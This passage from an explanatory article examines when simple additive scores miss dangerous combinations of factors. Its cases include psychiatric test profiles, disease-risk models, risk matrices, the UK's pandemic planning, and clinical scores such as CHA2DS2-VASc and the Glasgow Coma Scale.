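Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan drew on these results in a 1974 article on linear models, and Dawes returned to the subject in his 1979 paper *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. A proper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights are the best by some statistical standard, such as the smallest squared error. An improper model's weights come from another source, such as intuition or a decision to count every factor equally. Dawes argued that improper models often predict nearly as well as proper ones.

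A short calculation shows why. If the best weighted sum has a correlation of R with the outcome, any other weighted sum of the same factors has a correlation of R multiplied by its own correlation with the best sum. Suppose two uncorrelated factors with equal spread should have weights of 2 and 1, but the designer gives each a weight of 1. The two sums then correlate at

(2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / √(5 × 2) = 0.95.

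If the two factors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the correlation between the misweighted score and the best-weighted score rises to 0.98. Giving one factor half the weight it should have relative to the other would therefore lower a best possible correlation of 0.46 only to 0.44 or 0.45.

This explains why wrong weights do little harm, but not why leaving out combinations should be harmless. Dawes and Corrigan's argument for that relied on a further condition, that each factor points in the same direction whatever the values of the others. As Ganzach summarises the argument, terms for combinations will then add little to the variance explained, even if the true relationship is not a sum. Meehl's two items don't meet this condition, because answering "true" to the first is a sign of illness in people who answer "true" to the second and a sign of health in everyone else.

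When a danger requires several conditions together, adding a condition never makes things safer, so the argument for simple sums can apply. But when those conditions are rare, their separate effects explain little of the variance in the danger. The argument is therefore much stronger for test scores that vary across the whole population than for yes-or-no conditions that are usually absent.

### Ganzach's case for combinations

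Yoav Ganzach of Tel Aviv University returned to the MMPI question in the 1990s, starting with the clinicians' ratings. If the clinicians had picked up some valid pattern in the profiles, an analyst might be able to find it in their ratings and then test it against the diagnoses.

The pattern Ganzach found was scatter, which is how much a patient's scores differ within a family of scales. It is calculated as the square root of the sum of squared distances from the family's mean. Suppose one patient scores 70 and 70 on two psychotic scales and another scores 90 and 50. Both have a mean of 70, so a sum with equal weights gives them the same total, but the first has a scatter of 0 and the second a scatter of about 28. The second patient is more likely to be psychotic, because the diagnostic system of the time treated a single strong psychotic symptom as sufficient. Adding scatter to the total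 therefore moves it some way towards a rule that uses only the highest score.

Ganzach added two such terms to Goldberg's five scales, one for the psychotic scales and one for the neurotic scales. To avoid testing the model on the patients used to fit it, he used a second set of 402 profiles that Meehl had collected with Grant Dahlstrom.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Five scales | Five scales and two scatter terms |
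|---|---|---|---|
| 402 profiles | 861 profiles | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 861 profiles | 402 profiles | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The gains are about 2 and 3 percentage points of variance explained. They are small, but earlier researchers had repeatedly failed to find any gain in the same data set.

Some of the hospital staff had seen the MMPI results before making their diagnoses, so scatter might predict how staff read the test rather than how ill the patients were. Ganzach therefore looked separately at 300 patients whose diagnoses did not draw on the MMPI. For these patients, psychotic scatter was just as informative as it was for the others, and neurotic scatter was more informative.

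*Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists* (Ganzach, 1997), an earlier paper by the same author, shows how easily an analyst can miss such an effect. It used a single scatter term for all 11 scales. The term added only 0.002 to the share of variance explained, which was about 0.21 without it, and the study had less than a 10% chance of detecting an effect that small. A single term mixes two opposite effects, because high scatter points towards psychosis among the psychotic scales and away from it among the neurotic scales.

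Ganzach did not claim that the result would hold elsewhere, since it may depend on a diagnostic system in which one symptom was enough for a diagnosis. He suggested that other outcomes might also depend on extremes, such as success in professional football, where one outstanding skill may be enough, or on an obstacle course, where a runner may be only as good as his worst skill. The obstacle course is closer to a conjunctive danger, which arises only when several factors are present together.

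### Interactions in modern health prediction

Medical researchers now have far more data than Meehl did. The UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 volunteers, is large enough for researchers to test many combinations of factors at once. In *Machine learning for comprehensive interaction modelling improves disease risk prediction* (2024), Julkunen and Rousu used its data to fit models with an interaction term for every pair of factors. They compared these models with the Cox model, the standard model for the time until someone falls ill, which adds the factors' effects on a logarithmic scale.

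Estimating each interaction separately is difficult because there are so many pairs of factors. One of Julkunen and Rousu's data sets included 168 measurements of fats and other small molecules in the blood, which alone form 14,028 pairs. Their model gives every factor a short list of numbers and calculates the interaction between two factors by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding the results. This greatly reduces the number of values to estimate.

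They tested ten diseases with four sets of factors each, making 40 comparisons. Their main measure was the C-index, which is roughly the probability that, of two people, the model gives the higher risk to the one who falls ill first. Adding interactions between all pairs of factors produced a statistically significant improvement in 26 of the 40 comparisons, by 0.005 on average, or about five more pairs of people ranked correctly out of every 1,000. The model with interactions was not significantly worse in any of the comparisons.

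The gain was smaller for the factors in QRISK3, the heart disease and stroke model that British guidelines recommend. Including interactions between every pair of factors raised the C-index by 0.0018 compared with a plain sum. QRISK3 already includes some interactions with age, and these accounted for 0.0004 of the gain.

Julkunen and Rousu also checked how many people crossed the 10% risk cut-off at which the guidelines recommend considering treatment. The model with all the pairs put an extra 3.2% of the people who later had heart disease or a stroke above the cut-off, along with an extra 1.7% of those who did not. Julkunen and Rousu subtract the second figure from the first and report a net improvement of 1.5%, but the two groups differ greatly in size. If 5% of people fall ill, the model correctly flags 16 more people in every 10,000 and wrongly flags 162 more. A doctor could also catch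 more future patients by keeping the simple sum and lowering the cut-off, so the C-index is the fairer comparison.

For some of the interactions, a simple sum overstates the risk rather than understating it. In the type 2 diabetes model based on blood tests, the largest interaction was a negative one between glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. Both tests largely measure the same thing, so a sum counts high blood sugar twice. In the liver disease models, by contrast, high levels of acetate and glutamine together indicated more risk than the sum of their separate effects.

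*Association and risk prediction of 19 complex diseases with polygenic scores* reports comparable results from combining people's education with polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many gene variants. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, adding education to the polygenic score raised a similar ranking measure from 0.689 to 0.707 in Finnish data. Adding an interaction between the two brought no benefit for any of the 19 diseases, in either the Finnish data or the UK Biobank.

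Larger gains from machine learning may often come from extra information rather than from how the model combines it. *Characterizing the role of early life factors* reports that a model fitted to 150,000 UK Biobank participants predicted heart disease better than the Framingham score. But the model used 64 variables and the Framingham score used 7, so the extra variables may explain much of the improvement.

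### Why interactions are hard to find

Small gains might mean that interactions are weak, or that the data are too limited to show them. Julkunen and Rousu found that their model generally needed data from at least 50,000 people to do better than the plain sum. *Comprehensive benchmarking of machine learning methods for risk prediction modelling* notes that earlier comparisons in which the Cox model performed well mostly used small data sets, where a more complex model had little chance to show an advantage.

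The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). In a trial where half of N people receive a treatment and each half has equal numbers of men and women, the main effect is the average outcome with treatment minus the average outcome without it. The interaction is the treatment's effect in women minus its effect in men.

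Each average is uncertain, and its variance is σ² divided by the number of people in it, where σ is the spread of individual outcomes. The main effect compares two averages of N/2 people, and the interaction compares four averages of N/4 people:

variance of the main effect = 2 × σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

variance of the interaction = 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N.

Taking square roots gives standard errors (the typical size of the error) of 2σ/√N for the main effect and 4σ/√N for the interaction. Because the interaction's standard error is twice as large, an interaction half the size of the main effect has a quarter of the main effect's ratio of effect to standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up that factor of 4 takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

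A trial of ordinary size will usually miss an interaction. If it has an 80% chance of detecting the main effect, it has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. When an interaction does reach significance, its estimate is on average more than three times the true value.

The figure of 16 depends on how large the interaction is. Gelman's follow-up, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), works through three cases with the same main effect.

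| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Main effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |

The last row has the form of a conjunctive danger. Such an interaction is as easy to detect as the main effect, provided that half of the people have each factor. Rare factors change this completely. If each of two independent factors is present in a proportion p of cases, and outcomes vary equally in every group, the standard error of the interaction is

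σ / (√N × p(1 − p)).

With p = 0.5 this gives 4σ/√N, as before. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about 8 times as many people with p = 0.1 as with p = 0.5, and about 640 times as many with p = 0.01. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the tiny group that has both factors.

Measurement error affects interactions more than individual factors, as the psychologist W. W. Wittmann points out in a comment on the 2023 post. Analysts usually represent the interaction between two factors by multiplying their scores, each measured from its mean. If the scores are independent and 80% of the variance in each is real, with the rest due to error, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the variance in the product is real.

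Searching through many pairs also risks finding interactions that don't exist. If an analyst tested the 14,028 pairs of blood measurements one at a time at the usual 5% level, about 700 would look significant even if none were real. Leaving interactions out of a score may therefore be sensible, given the data available, even when some of them are real.

### Average accuracy and rare combinations

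The studies of MMPI profiles and of disease risk measure accuracy across the whole sample, and the outcomes they predict are fairly common. Almost half of Meehl's patients were psychotic, and the UK Biobank comparisons mostly involve common diseases. For such outcomes, the evidence favours simple sums, or sums with a few added terms.

A rare and deadly combination would hardly affect the C-index, just as it hardly affects the variance explained. Suppose that two conditions occur together in one person in 10,000 and always cause a disease within ten years, while 5% of the whole population gets the disease. Among 500,000 people, 50 would have the combination, out of 25,000 who fall ill. If an additive score places those 50 in the middle of the ranking and a better model moves them to the top, the chance of ranking a future patient above a healthy person rises by about

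0.5 × 50/25,000 = 0.001.

This is a fifth of the average significant gain in the UK Biobank study. A researcher comparing the two models would probably call them equally good, although one fails to single out 50 people who are certain to fall ill.

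## Risk matrices and risks that occur together

A risk matrix is a grid that people use to rate hazards when they lack the data to fit a score. One axis divides likelihood into categories and the other divides severity. The user picks a category on each axis and reads the colour of the cell where they meet. In the oil industry, according to JPT, green means acceptable, yellow means monitor and reduce if possible, and red means unacceptable.

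Users of a risk matrix rate one hazard at a time, so the matrix has no separate cell for two moderate hazards that become severe together. Most criticism of matrices concerns how coarse the categories are, but finer categories would not fix this problem.

### Adding or multiplying the ratings

Many organisations number the categories, often from 1 to 5, and either add or multiply the two numbers to get a single score. The choice between adding and multiplying can change how the risks rank.

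| Likelihood | Severity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Adding the ratings ranks the hazard in the first row above the one in the last row, but multiplying them ranks it below. The first three hazards have the same sum but different products, because multiplying favours balanced ratings.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects to both adding and multiplying risk ratings. The ratings are only ordinal, so a 4 need not mean twice as likely as a 2, and arithmetic on them has no defined meaning. Even so, failure mode and effects analysis, a common engineering method for finding weak points in a product, multiplies its ratings, and the car industry's safety standard adds them.

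Adding the likelihood and severity ratings makes sense if each category stands for a fixed multiple of the one below. For example, if each step up either axis means ten times the likelihood or ten times the harm, it also multiplies the expected loss (likelihood times severity) by ten, so hazards with equal sums have roughly equal expected losses. The ratings are then logarithms, like the points in a score that adds log-odds. Multiplying the ratings makes sense only if they are proportional to the actual likelihood and severity.

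Broad categories can cause errors under either method. Krisper repeats an example of two fuel leaks rated with a US military matrix. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category, but a single ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

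### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) asked how a matrix must be coloured for its colours to agree with expected loss. The 2009 Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the argument, which measures likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and imposes three conditions on the colouring.

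The first is weak consistency, which requires every point in a red cell to have a higher expected loss than every point in a green cell. Points with the same expected loss lie on a falling curve, because a more severe event must be less likely to have the same expected loss. Red and green cells cannot share an edge, because one of these curves would cross it, and some green points above the curve would have a higher expected loss than some red points below. The matrix therefore needs a third colour. Red cells cannot appear in the left column or bottom row either, because the curve for a small enough loss runs through all of those cells, including the green one in the corner.

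Betweenness requires that a small increase in likelihood and severity never turns a green rating straight into red. Any rising line from a green cell to a red one must pass through a cell of another colour. No two-by-two matrix can guarantee this.

Consistent colouring requires risks with equal expected losses to have the same colour as far as possible. Rectangular cells cannot exactly follow curves of equal expected loss, so Cox applies this only to red and green. A cell is red if its losses reach as high as those in other red cells and never fall as low as those in any green cell. The rule for green is the reverse. Other colours are for cells whose losses overlap with those of both red and green cells, or that lie between red and green cells.

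Together, these conditions make the whole left column and bottom row green and keep red out of the second column and second row. A three-by-three matrix with three colours can meet them with only one pattern.

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | green | yellow | red |
| Medium likelihood | green | yellow | yellow |
| Low likelihood | green | green | green |

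Even this matrix can rank risks wrongly. If each axis is divided into equal thirds, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is green, with an expected loss of 0.30. A 35% chance of an outcome 35% as bad is yellow, with an expected loss of only 0.12. The conditions guarantee that red outranks green, but not that yellow does. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many matrices in use do not meet the conditions. For example, most of the papers examined in JPT's review contained inconsistently coloured matrices.

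### When a matrix ranks worse than chance

The errors become systematic if likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more harmful events tend to be rarer. Suppose a company sets cut-offs at a 50% likelihood and a £500,000 loss. It rates a risk as high if both values are above their cut-offs, medium if one is, and low if neither is.

| Risk | Chance | Loss if it happens | Rating | Expected loss |
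|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | £100,000 | medium | £65,000 |
| B | 40% | £350,000 | low | £140,000 |
| C | 10% | £650,000 | medium | £65,000 |

In all three cases, the chance as a fraction and the loss in millions of pounds add up to 0.75. Among risks that follow this pattern, every medium risk has an expected loss below £125,000 and every low risk has one above it. The matrix therefore always puts a medium and a low risk in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get the order right half the time.

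Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, used real data to test whether matrices rank risks wrongly when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. They rated 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The correlation was -0.81, yet the infections rated medium had higher calculated risks than those rated low. Risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. Vatanpour and colleagues found a wrong ranking only after generating extra cases from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

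### Two hazards and their joint scenario

Replacing the categories with exact numbers would answer Cox's critique, but the problem of joint events would remain. In an invented example, a town has a 20% chance of a severe cold spell and a 4% chance of a week-long power cut over five years. The cold alone would kill 50 people and the power cut alone would kill 30. There is a 0.5% chance that both happen at once, which would leave most homes without heating and kill 3,000 people.

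| What happens | Chance over five years | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold spell only | 19.5% | 50 | 9.75 |
| Power cut only | 3.5% | 30 | 1.05 |
| Both at once | 0.5% | 3,000 | 15 |

If a risk register lists the two hazards with their separate death tolls, the expected deaths add up to about 11. The true figure is about 26, and more than half of those deaths come from a scenario the register leaves out.

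The two separate entries don't contain enough information to work out the missing one. From the likelihoods alone, the chance of both hazards striking at once could be anything from zero to 4%. The actual chance depends partly on whether cold weather brings down power lines. The separate death tolls aren't enough to work out the 3,000 deaths either.

The town could instead include the joint scenario in the severity of the power cut. The average power cut would then kill about 400 people, though none in the example would kill close to that number. If the town did the same for the cold spell, it would count the joint deaths twice. It could also rate the power cut by its worst case of 3,000 deaths, but it would then have to use the 0.5% chance of that case rather than the 4% chance of any power cut.

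The simplest solution is to give the joint scenario its own entry, with a likelihood of 0.5% and a severity of 3,000 deaths. A matrix allows this, but someone has to think of the scenario first.

### The UK's pandemic scenarios

The UK government's national risk assessment describes possible emergencies and rates their likelihood and impact. From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, it consistently ranked pandemic influenza highest. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, quotes a briefing for a new health secretary that put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year and the deaths in a "reasonable worst case scenario" at 750,000.

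The government had therefore given pandemics a very high rating, but the rating referred to a single scenario. The 2019 assessment had two main scenarios for infectious disease in humans, an influenza pandemic with 820,000 deaths and an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza with 200 deaths. The second was modelled on the SARS coronavirus outbreak of 2002 to 2003. Officials had not considered a new virus, other than influenza, that spreads through the whole population, although they had considered each of these features separately. The Inquiry called this a fundamental error, because SARS and the related disease MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

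The Inquiry identified five flaws in the assessments. The first was relying on a single scenario, and the third was largely treating emergencies in isolation. The Inquiry distinguishes compound risk, where separate emergencies interact and make each other worse, from cascading risk, where one emergency sets off others. For example, a pandemic may lead to a lockdown, then to heavy government borrowing, and later to less money for health care. The assessments had not examined the risks of a lockdown, and lockdown contributed to the 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

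A risk matrix can include a cascade if its users count the later harm in the severity of the first event. Compound risks are harder to include because they have no single first event to which users can assign the extra harm.

In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessments. He said that many risks were interconnected and could amplify one another, and that the method did not capture this well enough. Hammond agreed that it was something to explore, but the method had not changed by the time Covid-19 arrived.

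The criteria for including a risk may have made joint events easier to miss. The 2019 assessment excluded anything with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next one to two years. If two independent emergencies each have a 1 in 500 chance over that period, the chance of both happening is 1 in 250,000, so their combination would fall below the limit even though each would be well above it.

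Hammond told the Inquiry that officials could not plan for everything, and that the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity" for multiple pandemic scenarios. The Inquiry accepted that analysing connections between risks may take a lot of work, but did not think the effort made the analysis less important. It recommended a wider range of scenarios and a full analysis of how different risks could combine to make an emergency worse.

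### What the UK has changed

In its January 2025 response to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) said it had added an analysis of linked risks to the classified national assessment in 2023. The analysis covers risks that make others more likely and risks that would do much more damage if they happened at the same time. The government was also developing a digital version that shows which effects get worse when several emergencies coincide. In a July update, the UK Government (2025) said Cabinet Office teams could now use this tool and testing for other departments was under way.

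Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, explains that departments must show how long-term problems such as climate change worsen sudden emergencies. However, the government only encourages officials to identify links between sudden emergencies that coincide.

The public version of the assessment still mostly lists risks separately. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) plots its risks on a five-by-five matrix and gives a future pandemic a 5 to 25% chance over five years and a catastrophic impact. The impact rating covers seven kinds of harm and depends mainly on the most severe of them, much like a maximum rule.

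The register contains 87 "standalone risks" and 8 "linked scenarios". The linked scenarios appear to be variants of one hazard, not combinations of several. The matrix gives variants of a hazard the same number and different letters, as with tidal, river and surface water flooding (53a, 53b and 53c), and there are exactly eight variants after the first in each group. The 87 standalone risks could form 3,741 pairs. Most are probably harmless or no worse than the sum of their parts, so the government needs a way to select the dangerous ones. One such method is a fault tree, which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

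Reliance on single scenarios has changed less. The government told the Inquiry that it requires departments to consider several scenarios, but it kept the reasonable worst case as its benchmark for planning. A July 2026 progress report (UK Government, 2026) still describes one such scenario for each risk, although for pandemics the government now considers all five routes by which a disease can spread. A review now under way covers the use of multiple scenarios, and changes to the method are due from 2027.

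### Defences of the matrix

Many practitioners value matrices for the conversations they start. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, argues that matrices keep workshops focused and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts most of Cox's findings within their scope, but objects that testing a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs does not show how it performs in real use.

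This is a reasonable response to the criticism that the matrix is coarse, since an experienced group can notice that a colour looks wrong and change it. The group's judgement could also help with joint events if it includes people with the relevant knowledge. An engineer who knows that the hospital's backup generator is in the basement may point out that a flood and a power cut would be far worse together. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on a review of the UK's 2019 method, recommends bringing together people responsible for different risks for this reason. But a group that works through a list one hazard at a time may never consider how hazards combine, and if it does, it still has to add a new entry to record its conclusion.

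Robert Taggart and David Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology defend matrices in another way, by giving them stricter rules. Their paper *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) sets out a weather warning system in which the warning level can never fall when a hazard becomes more likely or more severe.

They show how an ordinary matrix can break this rule. Suppose moderate, severe and extreme rain each need at least a 10% chance to trigger a warning, and moderate rain at that level triggers a yellow one. A forecast with a 9% chance of each triggers no warning. A forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse triggers a yellow warning, even though the first forecast has a 27% chance of rain that is at least moderate.

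Taggart and Wilke solve this by nesting the categories, so that "moderate or worse" includes severe and extreme rain. The forecaster estimates a probability for each category, marks one cell in each column and issues the highest warning level among the marked cells. The first forecast now has probabilities of 27%, 18% and 9%, and produces a warning.

Their system can cover several hazards, but the designer has to decide how they combine. In one of their examples, a storm counts as severe if it brings hailstones of at least 50 mm, gusts of at least 35 metres per second, or both. A storm with 45 mm hail and gusts of 34 metres per second therefore counts as only moderate, even if wind-driven hail of that size does more damage than 50 mm hail in still air.

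A designer who knew this could add the combination to the definition of a severe storm. Forecasters would then need the probability of hail and wind together, which separate forecasts don't provide. The system also works with an index that already combines several conditions. Taggart and Wilke mention Australia's Fire Behaviour Index, which uses weather and the state of the vegetation to estimate how severe a fire would be. Forecasters can then use the matrix to warn properly about the combination, but only because fire researchers have already worked out how the conditions interact.

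## Clinical scores for stroke risk, coma and deterioration

Hospital staff often have to act within minutes, so they rely on additive scores that they can work out at the bedside. Patients with the same total often face different risks, which researchers can check using the outcomes that hospitals record. Sometimes the score gives a factor the wrong number of points or omits a useful detail, and changing the points or adding an item would fix it. In other cases the factors interact, so the right number of points for one depends on another.

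### A point for being female

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots to form in the heart. A clot that travels to the brain can block an artery and cause an ischaemic stroke. ESC (2024), the European Society of Cardiology's guideline on the condition, estimates that untreated atrial fibrillation makes such strokes five times as likely. Anticoagulant drugs prevent many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding, so doctors use a score called CHA2DS2-VASc, named after the items it includes, to help decide whom to treat.

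| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 2 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke, mini-stroke or similar clot | 2 |
| Vascular disease (diseased arteries) | 1 |
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 |
| Sex category: female | 1 |

The highest possible total is 9, because nobody belongs to both age groups. A woman with no other risk factor gets 1 point, the same as a man whose only risk factor is diabetes.

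In *Risk of ischemic stroke and utility of CHA2DS2‐VASc score*, Tomasdottir, Friberg and colleagues (2019) tested the score on 231,077 Swedish patients who were not taking anticoagulants. The table gives ischaemic strokes per 100 patients per year.

| Points from factors other than sex | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.22 |

Men with a total score of 1 had a stroke rate of 1.02. Women with the same score had a rate of 0.46, and they had none of the other risk factors.

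These figures are consistent with no interaction on a logarithmic scale. Being female multiplied the stroke rate by about 1.2 in both rows, while one point from another factor multiplied it by about 2.7. If a typical factor is worth 1 point, female sex is worth about a fifth of a point. On the risk scale, the difference between women and men grows from 0.09 to 0.20 strokes per 100 patients per year. Iakunchykova, Lange and Leon (2023), in *Multiplicative and additive interactions between risk factors for coronary heart disease*, note that researchers rarely examine interactions on that scale. But a score in which each point multiplies the risk already allows for this growth.

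At totals of 7 and 8, women had more strokes than men with the same total, so one point for female sex was too little. If otherwise similar patients showed the same pattern, the effect of replacing another risk factor with female sex would reverse, lowering the risk in healthier patients and raising it in sicker ones. The Swedish groups differed in other ways, though. The women had a median age of 82 and the men 75, and two patients can reach a total of 7 with different diseases.

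Age also explains much of the apparent effect of sex. Across all the Swedish patients, women had 1.53 times the stroke rate of men after adjustment for the other diseases in the score. Within the four age bands, the ratio ranged from 1.03 to 1.25.

### Does sex interact with the other factors?

*Female Sex Is a Risk Modifier Rather Than a Risk Factor* (2018), a Danish study of 239,671 patients, provides the best-known evidence that sex interacts with other stroke risk factors. Among patients with no points from other factors, 0.5% of men and 0.5% of women had a stroke or similar clot within a year. Women had a higher risk than men only at higher scores, and the interaction was statistically significant. In the title, "risk modifier" means a factor that has little effect alone but strengthens the effect of others.

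*Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* (Yoshimura, Providencia and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in the UK. Men and women had similar rates in the low- and moderate-risk groups, but women had higher rates in the high-risk group. That group includes everyone with 2 or more points from factors other than sex, so women may also have had more strokes because they were older or had more of the other risk factors.

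More detailed figures are less consistent. *Female Sex Is Not a Uniform Risk Factor in Atrial Fibrillation* (McGarvey, Lunn and colleagues, 2026) matched women and men from a large international database and compared their stroke rates within three age groups. A ratio of 1 means women and men had the same rate.

| Age | Women's rate relative to men's, no other risk factor | With one other risk factor |
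|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 65 to 74 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| 75 or over | 1.24 | 1.07 |

Only the two ratios for the oldest group were statistically significant, and McGarvey and colleagues conclude that female sex raises risk mainly in old age or in patients with more illnesses. But the ratio of 1.20 for patients under 65 is almost the same as the 1.24 for those of 75 or over. The ratio for younger patients was not significant because they have few strokes, which left a range of uncertainty from 0.91 to 1.59. A significant result in one age group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the effect of sex differs between them.

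In the oldest group, the excess risk for women was also smaller when patients had another risk factor, whereas an amplifying effect would have made it larger. There was about one extra stroke per 629 women without another factor and one per 952 women with another factor. Some patients with another factor were taking anticoagulants, which may have reduced the difference.

In *Risk of stroke in male and female patients with atrial fibrillation*, Nielsen, Brøndum and colleagues (2024) calculated the ratio of women's stroke risk to men's at each score level, excluding the point for sex, in six successive periods in Denmark. In 1997 to 2000, the ratio was 1.36 at a score of 2 and 1.01 at a score of 4. It rose steadily with the score in only one period, 2005 to 2008. The evidence that a full point is too much for female sex is therefore stronger than the evidence that sex interacts with the other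 factors on a logarithmic scale.

### Dropping the point

In 2024 the ESC recommended CHA2DS2-VA, a version of CHA2DS2-VASc without the item for sex. The ESC recommends anticoagulants at a score of 2 or more and asks doctors to consider them at a score of 1. It dropped the item because the effect of sex depends on age, and because the item complicates practice and leaves out non-binary and transgender people and those taking sex hormones. The ESC based its choice of score on expert consensus, not on trials.

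A doctor who followed guideline cut-offs exactly would treat the same patients before and after the change. Earlier European guidelines recommended anticoagulants from a score of 2 for men and 3 for women, so the higher cut-off for women cancelled out their extra point.

Several studies have compared how well the two versions rank patients by risk. Yoshimura and colleagues used the records of 126,428 UK patients not taking anticoagulants. *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA* (Lam, Romiti and colleagues, 2025) used an international registry of 21,260 patients, most of them on anticoagulants. *Female sex–related stroke risk in patients with atrial flutter* (Ounaslehto, Fesseha and colleagues, 2026) covered 2,409 Finns with atrial flutter, a related heartbeat disorder. *Gender and contemporary risk of adverse events in atrial fibrillation* (Champsi, Mobley and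 colleagues, 2024) covered 78,852 UK patients aged 40 to 75 who had never had a stroke. On the measure in the table, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Study | Outcome | With sex | Without sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshimura and colleagues | Stroke or other clot | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Lam and colleagues | Stroke, mini-stroke or other clot | 0.632 | 0.637 |
| Ounaslehto and colleagues | Stroke | 0.63 | 0.63 |
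| Champsi and colleagues | Stroke, other clot or death | 0.639 | 0.651 |

The only clear difference is in the last row, where the outcome includes death from any cause. Men in that study had a higher death rate than women of similar age and health, so giving women an extra point made the ranking worse. For strokes and clots alone, the adjusted rates for women and men were the same.

The right number of points may also change over time. In *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification*, Teppo, Lip and colleagues (2024) followed 144,879 Finnish patients. The score that includes sex classified patients better in 2007 and 2008, but by 2017 and 2018 the score without it was slightly better. In *Temporal Trends in the Association Between Female Sex and Ischemic Stroke*, Mills, Bucci and colleagues (2025) used a database of 1.2 million patients to compare women with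 similar men. They estimated that women's risk was 54% higher in 2000 to 2004, though this was based on few strokes, and still 9% higher in 2015 to 2019.

Dropping the extra point for women could lead to their undertreatment in places where doctors had used the same cut-off for both sexes. In *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke*, 11 of 81 women who had had a stroke scored 1 or less on the new version, compared with 1 of 80 men. These 11 women would have scored at most 2 on the old version, which is also below the European cut-off of 3 for women, so the new version would miss more of them only if the old cut-off had been 2 for both sexes. Lam and colleagues also give a reason for caution, since among the 3,747 patients in their registry who were not taking anticoagulants, women had 1.86 times the stroke rate of men (uncertainty range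 1.03 to 3.33).

The European guideline combines its score with other kinds of rule. It recommends anticoagulants for patients who also have hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (a thickening of the heart muscle) or cardiac amyloidosis (a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart), whatever their score. It uses a count rule for the anticoagulant apixaban. Doctors should halve the dose if at least two of three conditions hold: an age of 80 or over, a low body weight, and a blood test that suggests poor kidney function.

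### Many comas with the same score

The Glasgow Coma Scale measures how conscious a patient is, often after an accident. Staff rate eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, then add the three ratings. The total ranges from 3, for no response, to 15, for a fully alert patient.

The Glasgow Coma Scale's ratings can form 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 profiles but only 13 totals. Some profiles are unlikely, but each total in the middle still covers a wide range of conditions.

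| Total | Profiles with that total |
|---|---|
| 3 or 15 | 1 each |
| 4 or 14 | 3 each |
| 5 or 13 | 6 each |
| 6 or 12 | 10 each |
| 7 or 11 | 14 each |
| 8 or 10 | 17 each |
| 9 | 18 |

One patient with a total of 9 might open their eyes without prompting (4), make no sound (1) and pull away from pain (4). Another might open their eyes only in response to pain (2), make sounds but no words (2) and reach towards the source of the pain (5).

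*Those who speak survive*, a study of trauma patients, cites earlier research in which different combinations of ratings with the same total had different death rates. One likely reason is that a point on one component does not mean the same as a point on another. In *Association of Japan Coma Scale score on hospital arrival with in-hospital mortality*, the eye rating predicted deaths among trauma patients better than the other two ratings, and each point lost on it multiplied the odds of death by about 2.5. *Those who speak survive* also cites studies in which the movement rating alone predicted outcomes about as well as the total.

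Small differences in weight can compound with each lost point. Suppose each lost eye point multiplies the odds of death by 2.5 and each lost speech point by 1.5. A patient who has lost two eye points then has 6.25 times the odds of a fully alert patient, and one who has lost two speech points has 2.25 times. Both patients score 13, but the first patient's odds of death are almost three times the second's.

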